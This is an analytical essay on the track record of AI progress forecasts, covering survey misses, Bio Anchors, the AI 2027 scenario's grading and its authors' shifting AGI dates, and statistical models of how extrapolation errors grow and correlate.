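The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 because of two errors of about equal size. First, the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times the survey's figure, so the forecast would have been more than a quarter too low even with the correct growth rate. Second, the median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of 4.75, which is 1.4 times as large.

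Short-term accuracy is weak evidence of who will be right in the long term. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in the short term as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### Dates for human-level AI

Experts' dates for more distant milestones have moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues describe two surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. All these dates are still in the future, so the changes don't show that either survey's date is wrong. But a median that moves 13 years in one year was much less certain than it looked, and rewording the question can shift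 the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

A single wrong input can also throw off a detailed model. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human and when developers could afford it, with a central date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to the growth of effective compute, which Cotra put at 3.6-fold a year but turned out to be 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes almost 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 at the second.

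Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when they actually became three times as efficient each year. That estimate came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. When an analyst put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

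### Plateaus and jumps that did not come

People who predicted a plateau between 2022 and 2025 rarely gave a number and a date, so their predictions are hard to score. LeCun's 2022 claim about what text could never teach a model was specific, and it proved wrong within 14 months. The 2025 essay *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* describes progress as slow, with only moderate improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini. That description now looks inaccurate, though the essay's main prediction is still open.

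After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some commentators concluded that AGI was not close after all. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* objects that GPT-5 was the only evidence they had offered. In the 15 months after GPT-5's release, the best time horizon rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about 40 hours. The narrower prediction that pretraining would stall held up better, at least until 2026.

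Others expected too much. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 Anthropic forecast AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought this was on track that August. The forecast has a few months left. AI has come closest to fulfilling it in mathematics, but that is only one field, and the forecast was for most disciplines.

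Ryan Greenblatt's response to GPT-5 shows how hard it is to correct such an error by the right amount. The very large jumps that had seemed plausible at the start of 2025 had not happened, so Greenblatt lowered the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Greenblatt also expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate gives about 15 hours in November 2026, less than half of what GPT-6 Astra achieved. The correction to the growth rate therefore went too far, though the forecast for 2029 may still prove accurate.

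### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gave unusually precise dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario has AI greatly speeding up AI research in 2027, passing human level around the middle of the year and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was close to the AI 2027 team's most likely single year, and that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved later. Many readers took 2027 for the team's central estimate. The most likely year and the median can be years apart. If 2027 has a 20% chance, 2028 has 15%, and 2029 and 2030 have 10% each, 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls in 2030.

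*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the quantities predicted in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to January 2027 would become 32, and the events it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The single figure of 65% hides large differences:

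- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 13.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' intended forecast, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The estimate also depended on the choice of average. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They counted the scenario's account of mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects as described.

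The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research got one of the lowest grades, 17%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they had mainly been wrong about the starting level. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and expects 1.8 a year later, but the true figure rises from 1.0 to 1.4. Measured from 1.3, it has covered only a fifth of the expected increase, though it actually grew by four fifths of that amount. An error in the starting level delays every later date by about the same time, whereas an error in the growth rate causes longer and longer delays.

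The authors' own dates moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AGI up to January 2026:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
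| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Part of the delay in 2025 came from the AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Some of the change came from faster growth in time horizons and some from a change of judgement. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That cut is 1.6 doublings. At the four-month doubling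 time Kokotajlo was using, it accounts for about six months, or about a third of the total change in Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. Their largest miss came three months later, when they inferred from METR's report a speed-up that their model had given less than a 4% chance. The miss would be smaller if the true figure were near the bottom of METR's range. The model probably left something out, although events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

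Halstead had named a possible source of error in August. The model's input data dated from the previous December and did not account precisely for a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might bring unusually fast progress in 2026. Lifland had moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, partly because a similar adjustment in 2025 had worked well, but the surprise in November was towards earlier dates. An allowance for unknown mistakes should therefore widen a forecast in both directions, unless there is reason to expect mistakes in one direction.

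Other forecasters changed their minds at about the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that their predicted dates for AGI became later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a run of revisions in one direction is no reason to expect another. But the size of the revisions indicates how wide a forecast's range should be. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years during 2025, so a forecast made at the start of that year needed a range at least that wide.

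### How errors grow with time

Economists have tested extrapolation on technologies with much longer records than AI's. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs had been falling, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They assumed that the logarithm of each technology's cost, *y*, follows a random walk with drift:

this year's *y* = last year's *y* + μ + random shock

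The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. Each shock is permanent, so an unusually good year moves every later year too. A forecaster estimates μ from the past *m* yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The error then has this variance:

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which add K² of variance each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. The average of *m* changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The drift's share of the total is τ/(τ + m), so it becomes the larger part once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

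For a three-year forecast from six years of growth, the expected squared error is 3 + 9/6, or 4.5, times *K*², so the typical error is about 2.1 times *K*. But the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from only six changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3 when m = 6. The expected squared error is then 7.5 times *K*², and the typical error is about 2.7 times *K*.

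The same formula works for time horizons, measured in doublings. METR's horizon grew at about 2.0 doublings a year in 2024, 2.7 in 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, which suggests a *K* of very roughly 0.7. With six years of data, the errors are:

| Years ahead | Share of variance from the drift | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.9 | 4 |
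| 10 | 63% | 4.7 | 25 |

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by making forecasts from the data available at past dates and comparing them with what happened. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, mainly because good years tend to follow good years. Doubling the variance raises the three-year factor from 4 to about 6.5.

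Even that may be too small for AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with *K* at roughly three quarters of the yearly rate. For time horizons, that pattern would give a *K* of about 2.5 doublings, more than three times the value in the table. But the fastest technology in their sample, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at 3.3 doublings a year.

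A trend break makes the true error larger than the formula predicts, because the formula treats the drift as fixed. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had correctly measured growth of 2.0 doublings a year, and growth then rose permanently to 3.3. After three years the forecast would be 3.9 doublings too low, a factor of 15, before counting ordinary shocks. More data from before the break wouldn't help, since it would only make the forecaster surer of the old rate.

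Errors grow even faster if the drift keeps changing instead of breaking once. If it changes each year by a random amount with standard deviation *s*, this adds s² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6 to the variance of the forecast error, which is 14s² after three years and 385s² after ten. The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied did have trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

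A clear exponential trend can mislead forecasters. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined after an intervention. More capable models made worse forecasts. They recognised the exponential growth and raised the top of their forecast range, but didn't lower the bottom enough to allow for a decline. On series with linear growth and a similar drop, the more capable models did better, as usual. Epidemics have to end and AI progress may not, but anyone who fits an exponential to METR's chart could make the same mistake if their forecast range doesn't allow for progress falling below the trend.

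### Four kinds of uncertainty

Farmer and Lafond's formula covers ordinary shocks and the slope of a trend. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do some kind of work also has to decide what curve the trend follows, how well the measure captures ability, and what level of the measure is enough. The table gives a rough range for each, as the gap in doublings between a low and a high assumption:

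| Uncertainty | Assumptions compared | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Doubling time of 196 or 89 days | 2.2 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Shape | Yearly growth keeps falling or rising by 0.65 doublings a year | 0.7 | 5.9 | 57 |
| Measure | Horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Level that matters | One month or three years of human work | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

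The figure of 0.65 is how much yearly growth rose, on average, between 2024 and 2026. In the low case, growth slows by the same amount each year until it stops after about five years.

Over one year, the largest uncertainty is how long a horizon is needed. Extrapolation can predict the horizon fairly well, but not whether it will be enough to replace a team of engineers. Over three years, the growth rate is the largest uncertainty, closely followed by the shape of the trend and the horizon needed. Over ten years, the shape of the trend outweighs everything else. By then, even the middle case, steady growth of 3.3 doublings a year from 40 hours, gives a horizon of about 170 million years of human work, so the forecast stops being meaningful long before the decade ends.

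The row for the measure is probably too optimistic. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular population of tasks, so when METR adds new kinds of tasks, it changes the quantity being measured as well as the estimate. Greenblatt expects time horizons to stop being very meaningful once AI can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, because horizons will no longer predict well what systems can do in practice.

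More data on past growth would mainly reduce the uncertainty in the first row. To reduce uncertainty about the level, which also explains much of the disagreement between people who accept the same data, researchers would have to observe what happens in workplaces as horizons rise. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

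### Combining trends that share causes

Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence when the methods aren't independent. Kokotajlo was more confident in August partly because the model's three methods for dating an Automated Coder had "independently" given almost the same answer, as quoted in Lifland and colleagues. But the same person had guessed the inputs to all three, and all three fed into the same model of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views.

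The value of agreement depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If *n* forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average has this variance:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three forecasts with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, three forecasts reduce it by only 7%, and even a thousand would reduce it by only 11%. Averaging reduces the mistakes that forecasters make separately but not the ones they share. This may be why the 2022 tournament's median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones but still didn't beat a simple trend.

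Other technologies show how strongly the errors of two forecasting methods can correlate. Moore's law predicts a technology's cost from the passage of time, while Wright's law predicts it from how many units manufacturers have made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount. Production tends to grow steadily over time, so the two laws often give nearly the same forecast.

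Measures of AI progress have even more in common, because METR's time horizons, the ECI and coding uplift all track models from the same few companies, which depend on the same supply of chips and money. If investors pulled out, all three would slow down. A forecaster should therefore count them as little more than one piece of evidence, and give separate weight to quantities that can move differently, such as data centres already under construction, customers' spending, and people's judgements of AI work. Forecasters in the 2025 survey were close on most benchmarks but missed revenue by almost half, which shows that such quantities carry extra information.
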